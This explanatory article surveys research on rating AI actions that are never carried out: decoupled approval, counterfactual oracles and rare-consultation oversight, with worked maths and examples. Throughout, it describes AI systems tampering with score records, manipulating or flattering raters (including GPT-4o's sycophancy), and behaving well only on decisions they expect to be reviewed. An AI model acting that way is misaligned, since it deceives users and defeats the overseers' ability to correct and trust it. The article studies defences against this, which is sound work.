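# Asking human overseers to rate AI actions that were never carried out

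## What does it mean to rate an action that was never taken?

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. A person scores an action or prefers it to another, and training makes the better-rated kind of action more frequent. This works as long as the score reflects the quality of the action. But if a system's actions can affect the person giving the scores, or the software that stores them, the system can also earn a high score by changing the person or the software. One proposed remedy is to collect ratings on actions that the system does not carry out, since these have no effects that could raise their ratings. Researchers call this feedback on hypotheticals, or decoupled feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions both names.

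A personal assistant might manage a user's email, travel and shopping, regularly ask how satisfied the user is, and be trained to raise the answer. It can raise the answer by doing the job well. It can also alter the record of satisfaction, for example by opening the file that holds the scores and typing in a ten. Or it can make the user easier to please, by coaxing them over some months into scoring generously or into wanting things so simple that any assistant could provide them. A developer who looked only at the scores could not tell which of the three had happened. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) opens with an assistant that makes its user easier to please. Its example of altering the record is a different agent, which can press a button to add to its own score.

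Companies already train products on signals of this kind. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model's agreeable replies pleased people without the model altering any record, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it.

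### Policies, rewards and raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat. The thermostat's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation: turn the heater on below 70°F, otherwise leave it off. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it is not. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the reward. Because the reward here comes from an instrument, a heater that warmed the thermometer but left the room cold would earn the same reward as one that warmed the room.

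No instrument measures whether a personal assistant is useful, so a person judges it instead. The rater, or overseer, may be the user, a paid annotator or another AI model. People are slower and more expensive than software, so developers commonly use their ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how a rater would score new actions and does most of the scoring. Training on people's ratings or comparisons in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT's developers reused, was trained with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage, in which the reward model supplied the scores.

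The thermostat's reward describes one moment, but a person can take a longer view. If the assistant spends the morning comparing fares and books nothing, the user may still think the morning was well spent. Uesato and colleagues call such a rating approval. It covers an action as a whole, including the consequences the rater expects from it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed in 2014 that systems choose their actions by approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur does this by estimating the rating that a human called Hugh would give. A rater gives a foresight rating before knowing any consequences and a hindsight rating after seeing them, whether real or simulated. Ratings of unexecuted actions are foresight ratings unless somebody simulates the outcome.

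### Three kinds of influence

The assistant that types a ten into the score file gets a better rating by changing the world, which is influence through consequences. An assistant can exert this influence on the file, the user, or anything between them. If it deletes an airline's cancellation notice before the user reads it, it hasn't changed the score directly, but the user will now judge the booking on false information. Everitt and colleagues call such interference with the rating process tampering, and distinguish it from gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it.

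Influence through content needs no interference of that sort, because the wording itself can sway the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a simulated booking service in which the user cannot see that the assistant's attempt to book has failed, so the user may thank the assistant for a false report of success just as they would for a true one. Paid annotators can be swayed too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes labellers who approve incorrect answers because the language sounds authoritative. Strictly speaking, reading is also an event in the world, and an answer that changes a reader's mind has had an effect. It is convenient to set that effect aside and call an action unexecuted if it reaches only the rater and has no other effects.

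What the rater wants can also change slowly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that aims at her future satisfaction does better by soothing her worries than by holding her to the plan. Alice ends up content, though her earlier self might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues judge whether the assistant influenced her by comparing how her preferences changed with how they would have changed if the assistant had done nothing.

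Such change also happens through the consequences of actions, but it builds up over many interactions, so no single rating shows it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, typically relies on preferences from single interactions. The change can also be unintended. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows for changes in what people want as a by-product of optimisation.

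### Four arrangements

Suppose the assistant proposes to email the landlord and end the lease. The user scores the proposal, and only then does the assistant send the email. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval. The action is unexecuted only at the moment of rating, but that is enough to keep it from affecting its own score. If the assistant proposes to edit the score file, for example, the file is still intact when the user rates the proposal. They regard the scheme as impractical because a person has to answer before every action. It also does nothing about earlier damage. If the assistant edited the scoring software last week, the edited version processes today's ratings.

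Uesato and colleagues' own method, decoupled approval, lets the assistant act without waiting for a rating. In a given situation, the policy samples two actions independently. The assistant carries out one, such as booking a train. The other, called the query action, might be phoning a hotel. The user rates it in their own time, and training uses only that rating. Booking the train might still corrupt the record where the hotel rating is stored. But if the corruption adds the same amount to every rating, it favours no action over any other, so on average it doesn't push the assistant towards tampering. This guarantee doesn't cover what the researchers call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings specifically when the query is about those same actions.

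In ordinary RLHF, the rated action has no effect. A developer takes a prompt from a dataset, perhaps an invented request for a note declining a wedding invitation, and the model writes two replies. An annotator picks the better one, and neither is sent to anyone. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up the reply does not determine the next prompt either, so it cannot shape the situations the model will meet later.

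Live products collect ratings on much the same screens as annotation projects, so the two are easy to confuse. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Those answers have already reached the people who asked for them, so they are fully executed actions. Annotation of longer conversations falls in between. When the annotator compares replies at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the chosen one, so that reply affects what the annotator reads next. At the other extreme, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design in which an answer is occasionally hidden from people altogether and graded by an automated system.

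Simulated behaviour is further removed from the world than a discarded reply, which is at least word for word what a user would have received. A developer might use a learned model of inboxes, airlines and landlords to generate a week of the assistant's conduct, then show that week to a rater. As Uesato and colleagues explain, a policy that runs inside such a model cannot directly influence anything outside it, including the score file.

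The rater also has to be outside the simulation. In one environment that Williams and colleagues built, the simulated user does the rating. That user can follow the assistant's harmful advice, have a good experience and then rate later replies more highly, so the consequences of the advice can again influence the ratings.

### When only the consultation is hypothetical

Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes the reverse of these arrangements, in which the system takes the action but almost never consults the rater. Arbital's copy of the essay, *Human in counterfactual loop*, presents the idea alongside three familiar kinds of supervision, in which a system runs unsupervised, does what a person tells it, or acts while a person watches and can override it. Whenever Christiano's system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads, and it consults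 a person only on heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and uses the prediction as though it were the person's answer. An assistant that made a thousand decisions a day would consult its user about once every hundred days.

The design then depends on the predictor. Christiano argues that if the predictor is strong, any failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that human oversight would have let through anyway. He concedes that the design does not by itself stop a system with a motive to bypass the human overseer.

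Christiano lets the person give the real rating long after the decision, which gives them time to think. But if the system predicts the rating of someone who has lived with an action's results, an action that makes that person more lenient will also raise the predicted rating. Everitt and colleagues describe a related approach that guards against this, in which the system pursues the reward function its user would have arrived at if a fixed, harmless policy had been acting instead.

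### What each arrangement blocks

An arrangement blocks a kind of influence if training no longer rewards it. The influence may still occur for other reasons. For example, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that language models can pick up manipulative habits from the novels in their training data.

| Arrangement | Does the rated action take effect? | Influence through consequences | Influence through content | Slow change in preferences |
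|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before execution | Yes, afterwards | Blocks an action's effect on its own rating | Remains | Users still change; an action earns no credit for it if training counts only that action's own rating |
| Rating an alternative to the executed action | Not as a query; another action does | Blocks it if tampering moves all ratings equally | Remains | Users still change; only a general rise in generosity is sure to favour no action |
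| Rating a sampled answer, then discarding it | No | Blocks it | Remains | Users never see the answer; raters may change with practice |
| Rating simulated behaviour | No | Blocks it if the rater is outside the simulation | Remains | As for discarded answers |
| Predicting a consultation that rarely happens | Yes | Blocks it only if the predicted verdict predates the effects | Remains | Users still change |

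An AI can still influence a rater through the content of an action whenever the rater reads or watches it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about a training method in which an overseer scores how useful each action looks for the future without seeing its outcome. The method removes the agent's reason to set up later rewards, but the agent still has a reason to make the overseer think the action will turn out well.

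The entries on slow change are less clear-cut, because removing the reward for a change does not prevent the change. An assistant that learns from each rating separately gets no credit in June for having made its user more lenient in May, but the user's new tastes still affect June's ratings and therefore its training. Carroll and colleagues also note that looking only one step ahead does not remove every incentive of this kind. For example, clickbait earns reward immediately, while the loss of trust comes later. For annotators who see only discarded answers, Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts their preferences.

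Any protection also has drawbacks. A user who rates an unsent email to the landlord has to guess how the landlord would have answered, and Uesato and colleagues accept that approval may be harder to give for actions that nobody takes. A simulated landlord may behave differently from the real one, and a person who knows that a rating will have no consequences may give it less thought. The case for the remedy therefore depends on which influence over the rater it removes and how much accuracy, realism and attention the developer gives up.

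## Why would withholding an output remove the reason to manipulate?

Training gives a system a reason to manipulate people if manipulation tends to raise its score. If training scores only the answers that people never saw, persuasion can't raise the score, because those answers persuaded nobody. But an answer that nobody sees is useless. Paul Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop and Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers both address this problem by choosing at random which cases supply the training data.

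### Ten ratings in a million decisions

Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to pay a plumber's invoice. Under Christiano's scheme, it acts on its prediction of the user's judgement and asks for the user's actual judgement only if a biased coin lands heads. With a 0.001% chance of heads, a million decisions produce a million predictions and about ten actual judgements.

In Arbital's copy of the essay, the case for consulting people rarely is mostly practical. If each decision has only a tiny chance of reaching a person, one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine made in seconds. Christiano also allows for an electorate in place of the single overseer. He keeps the probability above zero partly so that overseers stay in practice, but mainly because the predictor needs real judgements to learn from. A capable predictor could need only a few, just as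 anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak predictor may need regular consultations, though many similar systems could share the results.

The system must not be able to predict the coin. If the user reviewed every hundred-thousandth decision, there would still be ten ratings, but a system that could count could behave well on those ten decisions and differently on the rest without any rating revealing it. A system that can't tell which decisions a person will review can't treat them differently, so the ten are a random sample of the million. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) quotes Christiano's conclusion from this that if the learner behaves well on the training data, "it really must behave well on test data", meaning the cases that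 nobody labelled.

That guarantee rules out a systematic difference between the two groups, but ten ratings can easily miss rare mistakes. A sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one bad decision if one decision in ten is bad, and a 1% chance if one in a thousand is. A developer worried about rare failures would have to consult people far more often. At a rate of 1%, the same million decisions would yield 10,000 ratings, and about ten of those would concern the one-in-a-thousand mistakes.

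### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply random selection to an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would choose that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone read its answer would remove this motive to manipulate people, but it would also remove any reason to give a useful answer.

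The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only on rare occasions called erasures. In an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the event in question and scores the answer by how close it came. On all other occasions, the oracle receives zero and shuts down before people read the answer. The reward is I × S, where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its honest expectation, such as minus the squared error. Since the oracle earns nothing unless I is 1, its best answer is the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

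This matters for forecasts that help bring about what they describe. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives everyday examples. Predictions of inflation affect inflation by changing what consumers do, and predictions of crime affect crime by changing where the police go.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small numerical example with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 when nobody sees a forecast. Once a forecast is public, a company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast figure. Ordinary scoring compares the public forecast with the profit that follows. If a company would make 6 without a forecast, a public forecast of 6 changes its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, for a squared error of 3.24. Raising the forecast to 7.8 raises the profit again, to 8.88. The only forecast without error is 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Ordinary scoring therefore trains the oracle to forecast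 10.5, although the company would have made 6 without a forecast.

When a forecast is erased, the company makes 6 regardless of what the oracle wrote, so a forecast of 10.5 has a squared error of 20.25 and a forecast of 6 has none. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network only on erased forecasts, its error on those forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero, because publishing an accurate forecast of the undisturbed profit pushes the actual profit 30% above it. The network had a single hidden layer and could only output a number, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of the scoring but is not evidence of how a system capable of persuasion would behave.

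### Cutting the path from answer to reward

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents the argument as a diagram. A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision, each relevant part of the world and each reward, with arrows showing what affects what. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be right. In the paper's example, an oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the oracle, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle gets full reward.

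The counterfactual oracle is modeled with a twin network, which contains two versions of the world that start from the same circumstances: the actual world, where people read the oracle's answer, and a counterfactual one, where nobody does. The reward depends on how well the answer fits the counterfactual world. The answer can still affect the actual world, but those effects don't change the reward. For example, the oracle would gain nothing if its forecast bankrupted a company, because its score depends on whether the company would have survived without the forecast.

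Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, diagram the oracle as it would actually run, with a coin toss choosing between two modes. In one mode, people read the answer and the reward is always zero, so the state of the world can't affect the reward. In the other, a machine scores an answer that nobody has read, so the answer can't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

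The conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. If the answer could affect the scoring machine, it could again influence the reward, through an arrow that the designer left out. The same paper notes that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code, which nobody would have included in a diagram of the game. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. Wei Dai adds that the people in charge of the scoring might change. An oracle that expected a hostile group to take over its training signal could score best by giving whatever answer that group would reward.

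### Why erase any real answers?

In principle, the erasures could be hypothetical. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that computes the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. As Holtman points out, this is difficult because the oracle's records contain no blank screens to learn from. One possible substitute is a past occasion when people saw the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

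*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes asking an AI to forecast as if its output had no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. But if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, any probability could be a valid answer. Actually deleting outputs avoids this problem by providing real cases of the hypothetical, just as Christiano's occasional consultations provide real judgements.

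Erasures can also help to measure influence. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adds a special message to the oracle's input whenever an erasure occurs, and has the oracle make every forecast as though it had received that message. Running the oracle without the message gives a second forecast, and the gap between the two indicates how far a published forecast could move events. For the fictional company, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5.

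### The same design as ordinary machine learning

Wei Dai restates the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, in which training compares the oracle's outputs with correct answers, or labels. Whoever produces the labels may see the question, but the oracle's output must not affect the labels. The oracle keeps learning while in use so that it can adjust as the world changes, though it may perform badly while adjusting. Training uses randomly selected episodes, and in his account an erasure is the selection of an episode for training.

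Everitt and colleagues argue that an image classifier can't change labels that people wrote independently, so training never rewards it for trying. Once in use, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the truth, whether or not they do.

Wei Dai describes Christiano's scheme as a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people. The oracle's answer is the predicted judgement, and the label is the judgement the person gives when the coin lands heads. The person need not see the prediction but does see the action, so a persuasive description can still win a better judgement. The profit forecasts avoided this problem because a machine could score them. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their oracle to questions a machine can score. Even a simple question can be demanding, since asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure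 occurs. No machine can measure an email's tact the way it can measure a profit. Decoupled approval, a later relative of these designs, keeps the human judge but asks about a different action from the one carried out.

### Oracles that learn from one another

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people read another's instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first might then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Someone who owns both oracles can follow that rule, but rival firms may not know what the others are doing. A comment on Wei Dai's post describes how their oracles could end up learning from one another's public forecasts.

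Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose two firms each use an oracle to forecast the profit of the company that would make 6 if no forecast were published. Each firm hides one forecast in a hundred at random, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it sees. When one firm hides its forecast, the other's is nearly always public, so each oracle trains on profits that the other's forecast has raised. Both forecasts rise until they settle at about 10.4, close to the self-confirming 10.5, even though neither oracle gains anything from its own influence.

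To fix this, the commenter proposes that everyone use the same random numbers in the same way, so that all the forecasts are withheld together. Both oracles would then learn to answer 6. But competing firms would have to agree to this, and one firm that didn't join could spoil the training data for the rest.

### Rewards beyond the current episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument applies to an oracle that maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which runs from one question to the scoring of its answer. An oracle that also pursued later rewards could use an answer that people read to make later questions easier.

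Whether training produces such an oracle depends partly on the algorithm. Another comment on Wei Dai's post describes a hypothetical algorithm that leaves a network unchanged after a success and scrambles it completely after a failure. If run for long enough, it would tend to preserve networks that arrange their own future successes. Gradient descent, the standard method, instead changes the network at each step to reduce its error on the current episode. According to a reply in the same discussion, most algorithms in use are known to optimise reward within episodes, at least roughly.

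A network can still acquire aims that its training did not reward. Wei Dai first argued that a simple, secure comparison with independent labels would make tampering with the score impossible, but later withdrew the claim. In the discussion's example, one network tries to minimise the real difference between its answer and the label, while another tries to minimise the number that the scoring machine records. They behave identically until they get a chance to corrupt the machine, so ordinary training can't tell them apart. Even the first network might try to change the label. The design therefore needs a network that acts as though it can't influence the label, even when it can.

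Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further than erasure in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset and keeping its published answers, and the results of those answers, from influencing its training or the choice of later predictors. This training, which they call consequence-invariant, doesn't reward an answer for its effects, however long those take to appear.

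They also argue that a predictor could cause the kinds of harm they consider only through coordinated errors across many questions. Predictors with such errors should be rare, and nothing in the training signal favors them. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if their assumptions about this rarity and the training process hold. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The method also depends on separating facts from things that people have merely claimed, and they give requirements for doing this but no finished algorithm. Because the dataset is fixed, the predictor can't adjust to a changing world until its developers assemble a new dataset.

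### Answers that matter because people read them

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the prediction may not hold once someone does. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) develops this objection with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much funding the startup gets and how hard everyone works. In Heitzig's numerical version, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. A counterfactual oracle would therefore answer 40%, but announcing that would lower the chance to about 31%.

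An oracle that allowed for its own effect could answer 10%, 80% or 90%, because announcing any of these figures would make it true. Its choice among them would determine the founder's future. Heitzig sees the danger in this freedom to choose, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced by what they learn.

Heitzig instead has the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. The set must contain exactly those probabilities that could result if readers acted on the whole set, on some part of it, or on no answer at all. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition, which exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem. For the startup, that set covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out the self-fulfilling 80% and 90%. In a variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer, the set runs from 10% to 90%. The rule leaves the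 oracle nothing to choose, but a founder would learn very little from a range that wide.

For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent whatever the oracle predicts. A flood warning, for example, is useful if it correctly describes what would happen without the warning. The objection also applies less to predicted ratings, because the assistant can use a prediction without anyone reading it. The user's opinion about paying the plumber is unlikely to depend on whether the assistant guessed it correctly.

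The startup forecast also did damage without any attempt to manipulate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a separate check for this, where a second instance of the AI assesses whether showing people the answer might cause harm but doesn't alter the answer.

### When the prediction of the person is wrong

Christiano accepts that a weak predictor will make mistakes that the person would have caught. But he argues that the system would still be trying to do what its overseer would approve, so it would not fail by having different preferences from the overseer. Wei Dai suggests that prediction mistakes might themselves lead to different preferences, because an imperfect prediction of a person might turn out to be a prediction of a humanlike agent whose values no human has.

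Christiano proposes a test for some of these cases. Developers could record the circumstances of a decision, have people think it over at length, and compare how well an AI and a human predict what those people conclude. He expects that even a weak predictor might beat a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. A good result would justify trusting the predictor on decisions like those in the test. The test would expose the failure that worries Wei Dai only if the mistaken values affected those decisions.

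## Does separating rated actions from executed ones stop tampering?

An oracle's owners can leave an answer unread, but an assistant that manages someone's travel has to book trains, and any of its actions might alter the record of its ratings. Decoupled approval lets the assistant keep acting but trains it on ratings of actions other than the ones it carries out. Uesato and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive for one form of tampering. In their simulated 3D world, an agent trained with the best version of the method tampered no more often than an agent whose rewards could not be tampered with. But the proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, which is unlikely to hold for human raters, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a language model.

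### A majority vote against false rewards

The method grew out of earlier work on decoupled reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reads full reward. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. Nothing the robot observes in the kitchen can contradict the shower reading, so it keeps going back. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-aggrandizing.

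Without further assumptions, no agent can solve this problem. The robot might be in a world where the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is true, or the reverse might hold, and it would observe the same numbers in both cases. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent given the true rewards. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Even an agent designed to allow for false rewards, treating the rewards it observes only as evidence about the true ones, can do almost as badly as possible.

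The proposed remedy is to let the robot learn about the shower while it is in the kitchen. In each state, the agent receives a reading of the reward of another state, chosen at random. The reading could come from a supervisor who evaluates a described situation, or even from stories, which show what people value in circumstances far from the reader's own. If at most q states corrupt the readings received there, and the agent can check the shower's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q of the votes are false. Checking from a single state that the designers know to be safe, such as the lab, is also enough. If every state has either safeguard, an agent that can always get from one state to any other learns the true rewards in a finite expected time.

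The vote works against false readings of any size, including those from a shower that inflates only its own reward, but the corruption has to stay local. If an assistant edits its scoring software, the corruption carries over to every later task, and a majority vote doesn't help once most of the states the assistant can reach are corrupt. By contrast, the method from Uesato and colleagues tolerates corruption in every state, provided that it shifts all ratings within a state by the same amount.

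### A decision process with corruptible feedback

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p over starting states, a rule f for how actions change the state, a reward function r, and a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. This model assumes that the agent receives exactly the reward that r specifies. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its corrupt-feedback Markov decision process adds a set K of queries that the agent can put to a rater, a set D of possible answers, and a corruption function c.

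In one step of this process, the assistant is in state s, carries out an action a and submits a query k. The rater's true answer is δ(s, k). The action changes the state to s′, and the assistant receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). Because s′ includes the condition of the score file and the user's state of mind, an action that alters either can also alter the rating the assistant receives.

The reward function r still defines the task, but here it serves only to evaluate the agent. The developer chooses the feedback function δ, which might return the user's satisfaction, a demonstration of the right action, or approval. Kumar and colleagues separate the two because an ordinary reward both defines success and drives training, and an agent can tamper only with the training signal.

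For approval, the queries are actions, and δ(s, k) is higher for actions the rater prefers in state s. Since the rater has already considered later consequences, the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. It learns to choose the action that earns the most approval now, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. Researchers call this myopic optimisation.

Learning is still impossible if the corruption can take any form, as with the robot in the shower. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that the corruption is additive and independent of the query: c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′), with one fixed offset c(s′) for each state. An example is a button that adds ten points to whatever rating comes next. The offset can depend on what the assistant did, but not on what it asked about.

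### The algorithm

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters θ to make highly rated actions more probable. Uesato and colleagues call the decoupled version DA-PG.

1. Choose initial parameters θ, then repeat the remaining steps.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw two actions independently from the current policy π: an action a to carry out and a query action k.
4. Carry out a, which leads to the state s′, and receive a possibly corrupted rating of k, equal to δ(s, k) + c(s′).
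5. Add α × (the rating received) × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ, where α is a small step size.

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(k | s) makes the query action k more probable. A high rating moves them a long way in that direction and a low rating only a little. The executed action a does not appear in step 5, so it affects training only through the offset it leaves in the rating. Using the same action for a and k in step 3 would turn the algorithm back into ordinary policy gradient training on approval.

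### Why the corruption cancels

Tampering still distorts individual ratings, and the distorted ratings still change the parameters. The proof concerns the average change. In a given state, this is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)],

where E stands for the expected value. The expression splits into two parts. One is E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)], the average change that uncorrupted ratings would produce. The other is E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)], the contribution of tampering.

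In that second part, the offset c(s′) depends on the executed action and the gradient depends on the query action. The algorithm draws the two independently, so the expected value of their product equals the product of their expected values, E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The last factor is always zero. Writing it out as a sum over the possible queries gives

Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

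because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Making one action more probable makes others less so, and a bonus that every query is equally likely to receive pushes the policy nowhere on average.

The step fails in ordinary training, where the executed action and the query action are the same. The offset is then largest for the actions that produce it, so training makes them more frequent.

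The proof covers the average effect of a single update. Uesato and colleagues also show that, for a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies, the expected update never lowers true approval. They don't prove that a neural network trained this way ends up with the best policy, but no such proof exists for ordinary policy gradients without tampering either.

### Two actions and ten extra points

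Suppose the assistant can either do honest work, which the user rates 1, or tamper, which the user rates 0. Carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. Uesato and colleagues use the same numbers in a small test case. The third column below gives the rating for each combination of executed action and query. The fourth column gives the ratings for a different kind of tampering, which raises a rating only if the query is about tampering.

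| Executed action | Query action | Rating if tampering raises every rating | Rating if tampering raises only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 11 | 1 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, because overseers always rate the action just taken. In both columns, honest work gets a 1 and tampering gets a 10, so the AI learns to tamper.

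Decoupled training uses all four rows. If the assistant tampers half the time, honest work in the third column is equally likely to receive 1 or 11, for an average of 6. Tampering is equally likely to receive 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The difference is 1 in favor of honest work, the same as if nobody had touched the ratings. It is still 1 if the assistant tampers 90% of the time, when the averages are 10 and 9.

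The ratings behind these averages are noisy, and random jumps of 10 can easily mask a difference of 1. If each rating has an even chance of jumping, a developer who averaged ten ratings of each action would find tampering rated higher about a quarter of the time. With 200 ratings of each, that would happen about 2% of the time. Tampering can therefore slow decoupled training even where it can't push the training in the wrong direction.

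Some departures from the assumption do little harm. An assistant that types a ten into the score file replaces the rating instead of adding to it. If the replacement lasts for one rating and half of the executed actions are tampering, honest work averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5. Honest work still scores higher, but its lead has halved and shrinks further as tampering becomes more common. If the ten stays in the file permanently, later ratings carry no information.

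### Tampering that raises only its own ratings

The fourth column shows a more serious problem. Honest work always receives a rating of 1. A query about tampering receives 10 if the assistant also tampered on that step and 0 if it didn't, so its average rating is 10 times the probability of tampering. At a probability of 0.5, tampering averages 5, and the two ratings are equal at 0.1. If the probability starts below 0.1, decoupled training makes tampering rarer and eventually almost eliminates it, but if it starts above 0.1, training makes tampering more and more frequent.

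These are the self-aggrandizing actions that the guarantee does not cover, and Uesato and colleagues concede that assuming they never occur is too strong for many real settings. They suspect a guarantee could still hold if the probability of choosing such an action stays small enough, which agrees with the threshold in the example. Decoupling still helps in that case, since ordinary training would favour tampering at any probability. But the threshold falls as the bonus grows. With a bonus of 1,000 points, training favours honest work only if the assistant initially tampers in fewer than one in a thousand steps.

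The threshold also applies only if the bonus lasts for a single rating. If one act of tampering raised all later ratings of tampering, every later query about it would receive 10, and decoupled training would favour tampering however rarely the assistant did it. An assistant with a 1% chance of tampering on each step would reach that point after a hundred steps on average, unless training made tampering much rarer first.

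Influence over people often raises their ratings of some actions and not others. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that might persuade its user that the services it can easily automate are also the most important ones. Suppose it recommends a meal-kit subscription and tells the user how much time it will save. A user who believes this will rate later proposals for subscriptions more highly, but their rating of a proposal to visit the dentist won't change. The change in the user's beliefs may also last for months. A uniform rise in ratings is a better model of a user in a good mood, or of a bug in the software that stores the scores.

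### Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query and the executed action independently is not enough here, because both draws still depend on the same estimates. While the estimate for tampering is higher, the assistant usually tampers and usually asks about tampering, so the ten extra points go mostly to that estimate. If the estimate for honest work becomes higher, the assistant stops tampering and asks mostly about honest work. Those ratings don't include the bonus, so the estimate for honest work falls back.

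The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query that led to it. Rare queries then count for more, so each estimate receives the same share of the bonus on average. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times with different starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured honest work on more than 80% of steps in 98 of the runs. Without it, they did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary Q-learning on approval they did so in none.

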